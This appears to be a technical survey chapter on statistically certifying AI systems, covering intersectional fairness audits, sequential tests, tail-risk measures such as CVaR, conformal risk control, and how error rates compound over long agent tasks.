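A system can be fair to men and women, and to black and white people, and still be unfair to black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race and gender each split the population in half, independently of each other. A classifier accepts every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. It therefore accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people, which is perfect parity on each attribute alone. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often have the same problem in practice, satisfying the constraint on each attribute while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

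An imperfect classifier cannot be fair to every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, it is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassified. The auditor therefore has to choose a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of certain protected attributes.

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Suppose the auditor wants every subgroup's rate to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence that all 1,024 estimates are right at once. Dividing the permitted error equally among the subgroups gives

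n ≥ ln(2 · 1,024 / 0.05) / 0.00125 ≈ 8,497

examples per subgroup. This is less than two and a half times the figure for two groups, because the number of groups enters only through a logarithm. Counting every group that some of the ten attributes define, such as "women over 40" whatever their other attributes, raises the number of groups to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 but the requirement only to 11,740.

Finding people from each subgroup takes much more sampling. Sampling each of the 1,024 subgroups separately takes 8.7 million examples in total. If one subgroup contains one person in 100,000 and the auditor can only draw people at random, that subgroup alone takes about 850 million draws. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes reporting confidence intervals for such subgroups, which at least show when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

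Kearns and colleagues avoid the problem of scarce members by changing the measure. They multiply each group's gap, relative to the overall rate, by the group's share of the population. The data then only have to grow in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of groups. The reason is that the weighted gap equals, apart from its sign,

P(in the group and accepted) − P(in the group) · P(accepted)

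which has degree two and no denominator that could be tiny. But the weighting also weakens the protection. A limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap permits any treatment at all of a group that makes up 1% of the population. To keep that group's own gap below 5 points, the limit would have to be 0.0005.

Checking every group becomes impractical when there are many attributes, since fifty yes-or-no attributes give about 10¹⁵ combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a known machine learning problem called *weak agnostic learning*, which here means predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes somewhat better than chance. If the classifier treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict the classifier's decisions. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions well, the classifier treats either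 the people the rule picks out or everyone else unusually. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for groups as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

Ordinary learning methods often work anyway. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to look for violations in a dataset about crime in US communities, checking all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define. They trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across these groups. Such a search is better at showing unfairness than at certifying fairness, because fresh data can confirm a gap it finds, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

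### Certifying some groups and flagging others

Dividing the permitted error equally among groups makes the margins wider than necessary when the groups overlap, because their estimates tend to be wrong together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the *bootstrap* instead. The method draws many new samples, with replacement, from the audit data. For each sample, it records the largest difference across all groups between the new estimate and the original. The 95th percentile of these largest differences gives a margin that covers every group at once.

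The plain form of this method fails because tiny groups produce very noisy estimates, which dominate the maximum discrepancy. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each discrepancy by the group's size and treat groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, more cautiously. In one test on synthetic data, they checked prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time, using 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input as groups. They could state with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of large samples.

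Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups that a model treats badly than for certifying that it treats groups fairly. A certificate must be correct for all groups at once, with 95% confidence. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are false, because they think a false flag does less damage than a false certificate. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people and 58 subgroups by race, gender and age. The method flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with an expected share of false flags of at most 10%. The lack of a flag doesn't show that a subgroup is treated fairly, since the subgroup may contain too few people to tell.

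### Audits that stop when the evidence is in

All these calculations fix the sample size in advance. An auditor monitoring a deployed system would rather check the results as they arrive and stop early if the system is clearly unfair, but with ordinary tests, each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm.

Chugg and colleagues solve the problem with a betting game. A sceptical auditor starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In each round she sees one decision about a member of each group, written as Y₀ and Y₁, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Her money is multiplied by

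1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

where she chooses λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing the decisions. With λ = ½, her money grows by half if only the member of the first group gets approval and halves if only the other one does. When both get the same decision, it stays the same. If the two groups' rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of her ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who declares the system unfair at $20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often she looks.

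For the bank with approval rates of 82% and 18%, an auditor who always bet λ = ½ would reach $20 after about 12 rounds. In practice the auditor doesn't know which group is worse off, so the method starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it after every round. The expected number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes a little over four times as many rounds.

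Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. They compared it with *permutation tests*, which shuffle the group labels to see what gaps chance alone would produce. Repeating a permutation test on each new batch of data without correction produced far too many false alarms. Tightening the standard with every batch fixed this but made the tests slower than the betting method to detect unfairness. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method's false alarm rate stayed below the limit, but the rate for permutation tests sometimes exceeded it, even with the correction.

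The basic game can only show that a system is unfair. If the auditor has not reached $20, the system may be fair or she may have stopped too soon. The version with a tolerance has the same limit, since it only detects gaps above the tolerance. To certify fairness, the auditor can reverse the bets. She plays one game against the claim that the first group's rate is at least 5 points higher and another against the claim that the second group's rate is at least 5 points higher, and certifies the system once both games have reached $20. If both rates are 50%, each game takes about 1,200 rounds on average with the best constant bet, and she has to wait for the slower one.

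In June 2026, Pitsiorlas and colleagues published an audit that can conclude either that a model's gap between men and women exceeds 5 points or that it doesn't. The auditor may send the model at most 4,000 queries. After each query, the method compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above 5 points and the best one with a gap below 5 points. The audit stops when one explanation fits sufficiently better than the other, and is inconclusive if this doesn't happen within the query limit. The researchers ran it 20 times for each model, on Adult and on ACS, a set of 2018 census survey data from California. The table shows the results for one of their models on each dataset, with inconclusive audits counted as wrong.

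| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 95% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

Stopping early saves many queries when the gap is far above the limit, but few when it is close. In these four cases, none of the audits that could stop early reached a wrong verdict, and those that failed were all inconclusive. For another model, however, 10% of the audits wrongly reported a violation. The perfect score in the bottom right corner means little, because the full budget there covered all 3,362 relevant people in the dataset, so the auditor could calculate the true gap. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also gave the auditor the model's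 internal scores. On ACS, this cut the average number of queries for demographic parity from 2,349 to 708, but it did not reliably help with equal opportunity, and a gap in scores is not the same as a gap in decisions.

These audits do not strictly certify fairness. Pitsiorlas and colleagues chose the stopping thresholds by analogy with a simpler test and claim no exact error rate for them. The verdicts also apply only to the people in the dataset.

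Decisions in a live system may also depend on one another. Henzinger and colleagues cover systems in which the next event depends only on the current state, and compute an interval for the fairness measure after every observation. One version of their method guarantees, at the stated confidence, that all the intervals are simultaneously correct. If the monitor cannot see the full state, they also have to assume that the system has settled into a steady pattern and that they know a limit on how long its past matters. Predictions require some assumption of this kind. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that no monitor can tell how fair a system will be in the long run if its behaviour may change in any way at all.

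### Fairness between individuals

A system can treat two groups equally on average while treating similar people very differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the standard definition of individual fairness. The definition requires a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the purpose at hand. For every pair of people, their chances of each outcome may differ by at most d(x, y). If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

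The average violation over random pairs would be easy to estimate, because it has degree two. But the definition limits the maximum violation over all pairs, and a sample can always miss the worst pair. Somebody also has to supply the similarity measure. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, note that no method can guarantee fairness for all pairs when a panel of experts has judged the similarity of only a small random sample of them.

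They propose a weaker requirement that can be certified from samples. Within each of many large sets of pairs, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average dissimilarity by only a small tolerance. As with subgroups, the number of judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, but it is also inversely proportional to the share of pairs in the smallest set. The requirement still protects many individuals. For example, if the pairs in a set are on average 0.01 apart and the tolerance is 0.01, at least 90% of them satisfy the original definition with an allowance of 0.2, on a scale where predictions run from −1 to 1.

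Fairness for all pairs can sometimes be proved without sampling. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) treats it as a hyperproperty and combines two copies of a neural network into a product network, whose input is a pair of people. A verification program then either proves that no two similar people get different decisions or finds a pair who do. This requires the network's weights, and the search is extremely slow in the worst case. The paper applies the method to networks for tables of personal data and counts two people as similar if no feature differs by more than a set amount.

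An evaluator can test a language model that screens job applications by submitting each application twice, changing only the name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Each pair scores 1 if only the first version gets an interview, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the results agree. The effect of the name is the average score, with each pair counted as one example, and 2,952 pairs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A small effect doesn't imply a small gap between groups, because even if names have no effect, the model may select one group more often based on the schools or neighbourhoods its members mention.

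### Taking legitimate differences into account

In the bank example, comparing applicants within each branch removed the gap. This worked because there were only two branches, each with plenty of applicants. If the legitimate factor is exact income, few applicants have the same income, so there may be nobody to compare.

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful general test exists for whether decisions depend on the group, given a continuous factor such as income. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% in every situation where decisions do not depend on the group given income, its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5%, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. This is because the far decimal places of income could carry information about group membership.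 Decisions based on those decimals would depend on income alone, but in any finite sample they could look exactly like decisions based on the group.

Testing becomes possible again under assumptions that rule out implausible cases, such as a bank whose decisions depend on the tenth decimal place of an applicant's income. An auditor can sort incomes into bands and compare applicants within each band, but may then mistake the effect of income differences within a band for discrimination. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts both the decision and the group from income and then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which is plausible when the chances of approval and of group membership both change smoothly with income.

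They also mention that the impossibility disappears when the auditor knows how likely each group is at every value of the factor. This exception suits tests of language models. In the test with changed names, the evaluator can assign names by coin toss, so each group has a probability of 50% whatever the rest of the application contains. An auditor using records of past decisions about real people isn't guaranteed to know these probabilities.

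### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Most AI products combine several components, and certifying each component as fair does not certify the whole product. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) illustrates this with two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, who compete for one space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 80%. The household advertiser has good reason to expect different purchases from them, and bids for the first with probability 70% and the second with probability 20%. Each advertiser is fair by its own standard, but if the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advert with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

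Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for almost any two tasks, whatever rule decides between competing bids. One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and ask only that one whether it wants the space. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person sees the job advert with probability 40%. However, the space sometimes stays empty even though the other advertiser would have wanted it.

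Small permitted differences can also accumulate. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, so a college is allowed to admit one with probability 20% and the other with 10%. If both apply to five colleges that each do this independently, their chances of getting at least one place are 67% and 41%. The gap in the outcome that matters most to them is 26 points, although every college stayed within its limit of 10.

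An auditor can avoid these errors by sampling the final outcomes of the whole system, since the same statistics apply whether a decision comes from one component or ten. The difficulty is getting the necessary data. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose hiring is balanced by race and gender but whose job adverts compete with others that legitimately target parents. Parents of a particular race and gender may then rarely see the employer's adverts, and the employer may not be allowed to ask applicants whether they have children.

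## Can harm to the worst-off be certified when the average looks safe?

Suppose an evaluator scores the harm a system does to each user from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). One system does harm of 0.01 to every user, while another does harm of 1 to one user in a hundred and none to the rest. The average is 0.01 in both cases, so a certificate for average harm cannot distinguish them. Comparing groups won't help either if the badly harmed users have no recorded attribute in common.

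Other measures describe how the harm is spread. The *β-quantile* is the smallest number x such that at least a share β of users suffer a loss of x or less. Finance calls it value at risk. *CVaR* is the average of the quantiles above β, so it gives the average loss among the worst-off share 1 − β. The *Gini coefficient*, best known from statistics on income inequality, compares the losses X and X′ of two randomly chosen users:

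G = E|X − X′| / (2 · E[X])

It is 0 when everyone suffers equally and close to 1 when a few people bear almost all the harm.

| Measure | 0.01 to everyone | 1 to one user in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99% quantile | 0.01 | 0 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.99 |

The quantile makes the second system look better, because exactly 99% of its users suffer nothing. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR for this reason when they limit the toxicity of a language model's answers in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. The Gini coefficient does not measure the amount of harm. A system that does the maximum harm to everyone scores a perfect 0, so a limit on the Gini coefficient is only useful alongside a limit on the mean.

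A single certified limit on CVaR also covers every group that makes up at least 1% of users, including groups nobody thought to define, because no such group can have a higher average loss than the worst-off 1%. This requires each example to be a person. An evaluator who samples single uses can't distinguish a system that harms every user in 1% of their uses from one that always harms the same 1% of users.

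### CVaR as a minimum of averages

CVaR is not a per-example average, but a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 comes close to making it one:

CVaR = min over ρ of { ρ + E[max(X − ρ, 0)] / (1 − β) }

For any fixed ρ, the expression in braces is the average of a score computed from one example at a time. It is smallest when ρ is the β-quantile, and its minimum is the CVaR. An evaluator can therefore guess ρ from a pilot sample and bound the average score on fresh data. The result is a valid upper bound on CVaR even if the guess was poor. With ρ = 0, the bound is the mean divided by 1 − β. For example, a mean of 0.01 limits the CVaR of the worst tenth to 0.1, but limits that of the worst 1% only to 1, which is already the highest possible value.

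Dividing by 1 − β makes the scores large. For the worst tenth, they can reach 10, so Hoeffding's inequality requires up to 59,915 examples for an upper limit with a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, compared with 600 for the mean. Few scores are close to 10, so sharper methods can require far fewer examples.

The formula also affects how rival estimates can be compared. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a property *elicitable* if there is a score, computed from an estimate and one observed loss, whose average is lowest only when the estimate is correct. Squared error is such a score for the mean. For the 90% quantile, the score is 0.9 times the amount by which the loss exceeds the estimate, or 0.1 times the amount by which it falls short. CVaR has no such score, a result Fissler and Ziegel credit to Gneiting and others.

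An example shows why. At one site every user suffers a loss of 0.5. At another, 5% suffer a loss of 1 and the rest nothing. The CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.5 at both. If a suitable score existed, the estimate 0.5 would have the lowest average at each site, and therefore also in an equal blend of the two. But in the blend, the worst tenth consists of 2.5% of users with a loss of 1 and 7.5% with a loss of 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.625. (A system can therefore meet a CVaR limit at each of two sites and exceed it overall.)

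Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, the quantile and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, refuting a conjecture that this was impossible. So two auditors who disagree about a system's CVaR can use fresh data to tell whose estimate is better, provided each also states the quantile. Elicitability doesn't decide whether a property can be certified, since the variance, like CVaR, isn't elicitable on its own, yet it is easy to bound.

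### One band for the whole distribution

Let F(x) be the share of users whose loss is at most x, and Fₙ(x) the same share in a sample of n. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, from 1956 with its best constant added in 1990, states that

P(the largest gap |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| over all x is at least ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side is the same as Hoeffding's, so the number of examples needed to estimate one rate is also enough to estimate the share of users above every possible level of harm. With 18,445 examples, all of these estimates are within one percentage point of the true shares, at 95% confidence.

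*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) turns such bands into certificates for machine learning systems. If the true curve F lies above a known lower curve, every quantile of the true losses lies below the corresponding quantile of the lower curve. The same holds for any weighted average of quantiles, including the mean and CVaR. One band bounds all these measures at once, so a regulator can choose among them after seeing the data without invalidating the certificate.

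They tested this on a model that lists the objects in a photograph. The loss is the average of the share of objects the model misses and the share of absent object types it wrongly lists. Each method used 500 examples to choose one of 500 confidence thresholds and gave a guarantee at 95% confidence. The actual losses in the table are for the threshold that the tightest method chose.

| Measure | Actual loss | Tightest guarantee | Guarantee from a band of equal width |
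|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.142 |
| 90% quantile | 0.132 | 0.166 | 0.287 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 0.207 | 0.419 | 0.971 |

The last figure is so poor because dividing the permitted error among 500 thresholds makes the band about 0.096 wide. The true share of cases with the maximum loss could then be as high as 9.6%, which is nearly all of the worst tenth. For the worst 1%, a one-sided band of constant width gives no information until the sample reaches 14,979, even with a single threshold. The tightest guarantee for CVaR uses a band that narrows towards the extremes, where sample shares vary less, but the guarantee is still twice the actual loss.

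Choosing a system for its average can also leave the worst cases worse off. On a task of recognising emotions in Reddit comments, the threshold with the lowest guaranteed mean (0.147) had a guaranteed CVaR of 0.700. Choosing for CVaR lowered the guaranteed CVaR to 0.570 but raised the guaranteed mean to 0.241.

*Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to the Gini coefficient and other measures of inequality. The Gini coefficient has the mean in its denominator, so bounding it requires a lower limit on losses as well as an upper one. If harm is rare, say 1% of 18,445 users, the equal-width band allows a true share anywhere from 0 to 2%. The mean could then be zero, so the band gives no useful limit on the Gini coefficient.

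More recent work has tried to close the gap between the guaranteed limit and the actual loss. Chen and colleagues add a margin based on the bell curve to the observed CVaR, but the method is guaranteed to work only as the sample size approaches infinity. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 200 examples, and the limit held in only about 84% of trials, which they count as a failure.

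The paper's own method covers a batch of future cases and is valid for any sample size. The 200 known losses divide the scale into 201 intervals, and every way of distributing the future cases among the intervals is equally likely. For example, with one known loss and two future ones, there is a one-third chance each that none, one or both of the future losses are higher than the known one. The method treats each future loss as if it were at the top of its interval and finds a limit that holds for the required share of these arrangements. On the photographs, the average gap between the CVaR limit and the actual CVaR was 0.082, compared with 0.325 for the best earlier method with a valid guarantee. The evaluator still has to know the maximum possible loss, because the top interval ends there.

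### Adjusting a system until its risk is acceptable

*Conformal risk control* uses test data to choose a setting for a system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with a dial λ, such as the strictness of a guardrail, and n examples whose losses Lᵢ(λ) are known at every setting. If B is the maximum loss and α the limit, the method picks the lowest setting for which

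(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B accounts for the worst possible loss on the next example. If a stricter setting never increases the loss on any example, and the strictest setting always keeps the loss at or below α, the expected loss on the next example is at most α.

A guarantee that holds only in expectation is weaker than a certificate, because the expectation also averages over the samples the evaluator might have drawn. In a test of tumour detection in images, with a limit of 0.1, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 trials with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so many individual trials exceeded the limit. For an agent that takes many steps, a guarantee for the average step would be weaker still.

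The method can also limit CVaR if we replace Lᵢ with the score from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For the worst 1% with ρ = 0, that score can reach 100. Certifying a CVaR limit of 0.1 then requires at least 999 examples, even if none of them shows any loss.

The guarantee can fail when losses are not monotone, that is, when a stricter setting sometimes increases the loss. A stricter guardrail misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless prompts, so the total harm may fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their counterexample has many bad settings, whose losses vary independently, and one safe setting at the end. Suppose there are 1,000 bad settings with a true loss rate of 20%, the limit is 10%, and the evaluator has 100 examples. Each bad setting has a 0.23% chance of looking acceptable, but the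 chance that at least one does is 90%. The method picks the first setting that looks acceptable, so the expected loss is about 18%. The same selection effect occurs when an evaluator reports the best of 20 guardrail prompts.

Two results from 2026 restore the guarantee with a correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, February 2026) proves that the expected loss exceeds α by at most a *stability* term, which measures how much the loss changes when one example is removed from the data used to choose the setting. The excess is small if the average loss changes smoothly with the setting, crosses α steeply, and doesn't come near α at two widely separated settings. For an image classifier that may decline to answer, the estimated excess was 0.006 with 1,000 examples. That estimate came from resampling the data, and there is no proof yet that such estimates are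 reliable.

In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (April 2026), Aldirawi, Li and Guo bound the excess without assuming stability. They assume n i.i.d. examples, a known maximum loss B, a finite number m of settings, and a last setting whose true average loss is within the limit. The excess is then at most about B · √(ln(2m) / 2n), plus a smaller term. With 100 settings and B = 1, the total is 0.056 for 1,000 examples and 0.018 for 10,000. An evaluator can remove the excess by aiming for a limit lower by this amount, but the last setting must then meet the lower limit too. Aldirawi, Li and Guo also prove that the excess can't in general shrink at a faster rate under this selection rule.

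In a test on photographs, the loss penalised both missed objects and long lists of objects. The uncorrected method exceeded the limit of 0.33 in about 48% of random splits of the data, and the corrected one in about 1%, but the corrected method listed 8.7 objects on average instead of 5.1. The theorem doesn't fully explain this success, because with 2,500 examples and 200 settings it requires the last setting to have an average loss below about 0.29, and the observed average was about 0.32.

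### When losses have no maximum

Every limit on a mean or a CVaR so far has relied on a known maximum loss. Bahadur and Savage proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956) that without some restriction on the possible losses, no sample size yields a useful upper limit on the mean.

A construction in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows how a rare loss that testing misses can invalidate a limit on the average, as in the argument about the worst input. Suppose a method with 95% confidence reports an average cost of at most $1 per use whenever a million tests show no loss. A system that causes a loss of $2.9 million with a probability of about 0.7 in a million has an average cost of $2, but half of all samples of a million uses contain no loss, so the method is wrong at least half the time. A more cautious method that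 reports $1,000 fails in the same way if the loss is a thousand times as large. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), an interval for the average that has its stated confidence level for every distribution must have infinite expected length, even when the actual losses are ordinary.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that letting the evaluator decide during testing when to stop doesn't help. Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help either, unless the evaluator also knows an upper bound on it. The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the average offers no protection, because its width is zero when a million tests all show no harm.

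The theorem doesn't apply to quantiles, because we can use a sample to bound how often losses exceed the largest one observed, however large those losses are. But the 99% quantile doesn't reflect how bad the worst 1% of cases are, which is why the second system at the start looked safe by that measure. The theorem does apply to CVaR, because CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so any upper bound on it would also be an upper bound on the mean.

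If no loss can exceed $1 million, the rule of three applies again, and certifying an average cost of at most $1 per use takes about three million tests with no loss. Better statistical methods can't reduce that number much. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) studies an interval that, in large samples, is already about as narrow as any valid one can be. The maximum loss has to come from outside the data, and for catastrophes there may be no credible figure. An insurer can set a maximum by capping each payout, but the certificate then covers the insurer's costs and omits any harm to victims above the cap.

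## Does a small error rate per step bound the harm of a long task?

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as running a command, reading a file or sending an email. One complete task is an *episode*, and its number of steps is its *horizon*, H. If steps fail independently, the formula for repeated uses also applies to steps, so with an error rate of q per step, an episode contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ. At one error per 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step task again has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

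Unless errors at different steps are independent, an error rate of 0.1% per step doesn't determine how many 1,000-step episodes contain an error. The share could be as low as 0.1%, if the errors are concentrated in a few episodes where every step is wrong, or as high as 100%, if each episode contains exactly one error.

The *union bound* holds for any kind of dependence. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

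P(any error) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_H

where q₁ is the probability of an error at step 1, and so on. To keep the risk per episode below δ, it is therefore enough to keep the risk at each step below δ/H. For a limit of 1% and 1,000 steps, that is one error in 100,000 steps.

### Testing steps or testing episodes

An evaluator can certify the 1% limit by running whole episodes and scoring each one 1 if anything harmful happens in it and 0 otherwise. At 95% confidence, this takes 299 episodes without a failure. The evaluator can instead test single steps. About 300,000 independent steps without a failure put the error rate below one in 100,000 at the same confidence, and the union bound then keeps the chance of harm in a 1,000-step episode below 1%. Both tests take about the same total number of steps.

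As with batches of uses, the episodes have to be independent of one another, but the steps within an episode don't. The step test requires independent steps drawn from the situations the agent will meet in deployment, which depend on its earlier actions. An evaluator could get these by drawing one random step from each of 300,000 real episodes, but would have to run about 150 million steps to reach them. Prepared test situations require running far fewer steps, but the agent's error rate in them may differ from its error rate in situations that result from its own actions.

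Counting steps also gives a loose upper limit on the risk per episode when errors cluster. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 episodes of 1,000 steps each and finds 50 errors, all in one episode. The observed error rate is one in 6,000 steps, so the union bound gives a risk of 16.7% per episode, even before adding a margin for chance. If the evaluator counts episodes instead, one failure in 300 gives an upper limit of 1.6%.

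### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If steps failed independently and at the same rate, an agent's success rate would fall exponentially with the length of the task. The best-known data on this come from METR, a research organisation that tests agents mainly on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in skilled-human time, at which a curve fitted to the agent's results gives a 50% success rate.

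In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant *hazard rate* fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of human work, given no failure so far. When it is constant, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so success falls off somewhat sooner than a constant hazard rate would predict.

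In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which gives the success rate at length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard stays constant during the task if k = 1, falls if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. The following month, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

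The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates a safety certificate requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 3 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

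A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents become no more reliable as they work. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each minute on half of all tasks, and a 0.1% chance on the other half. In the first minute, 5% of runs fail. After an hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and only 0.12% of them fail in the next minute. The hazard appears to have fallen by a factor of about 40, although it was constant in every task. METR's results do contain large differences between tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

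*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever a Weibull curve with k below 1 fits the success rates, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards also fits them, and so does a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Running each task several times can help separate these explanations. If tasks differ only in difficulty and share one within-task shape k, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is S(2^(1/k) · t), where S(t) is the success rate for single runs, so an evaluator can compare the two curves.

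Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks. The estimates point to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release and three of five in the newer one. This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short one, which METR's data cannot confirm.

An error rate measured on short tasks can be too low for the same steps in a longer task. In a controlled experiment, Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the main cause. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from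 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. These chains are much simpler than the work of real agents.

### What happens after an error

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most of which had a label for every step. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

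When errors cluster like this, the independence formula overestimates how many episodes contain an error. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of the software steps would be wrong in the long run. A 28-step task, the average length in that data, would then have a 57% chance of containing an error, compared with 75% if the steps were independent and had the same overall error rate.

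The clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors are not randomly assigned, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the clustering. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

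Agents also correct some of their errors, but estimates of how often vary with what counts as an error:

- Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted local errors such as typing into the wrong field, and agents resolved 725 of 1,403 without help.
- Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered only if the agent went on to solve the task after its first mistake, which happened in 30.5% of runs.
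- In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), leading agents resumed from the middle of their own failed runs and rescued only 22 to 24% of them. Most of these failures came from bad decisions that produced no visible warning.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter a lot. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%.

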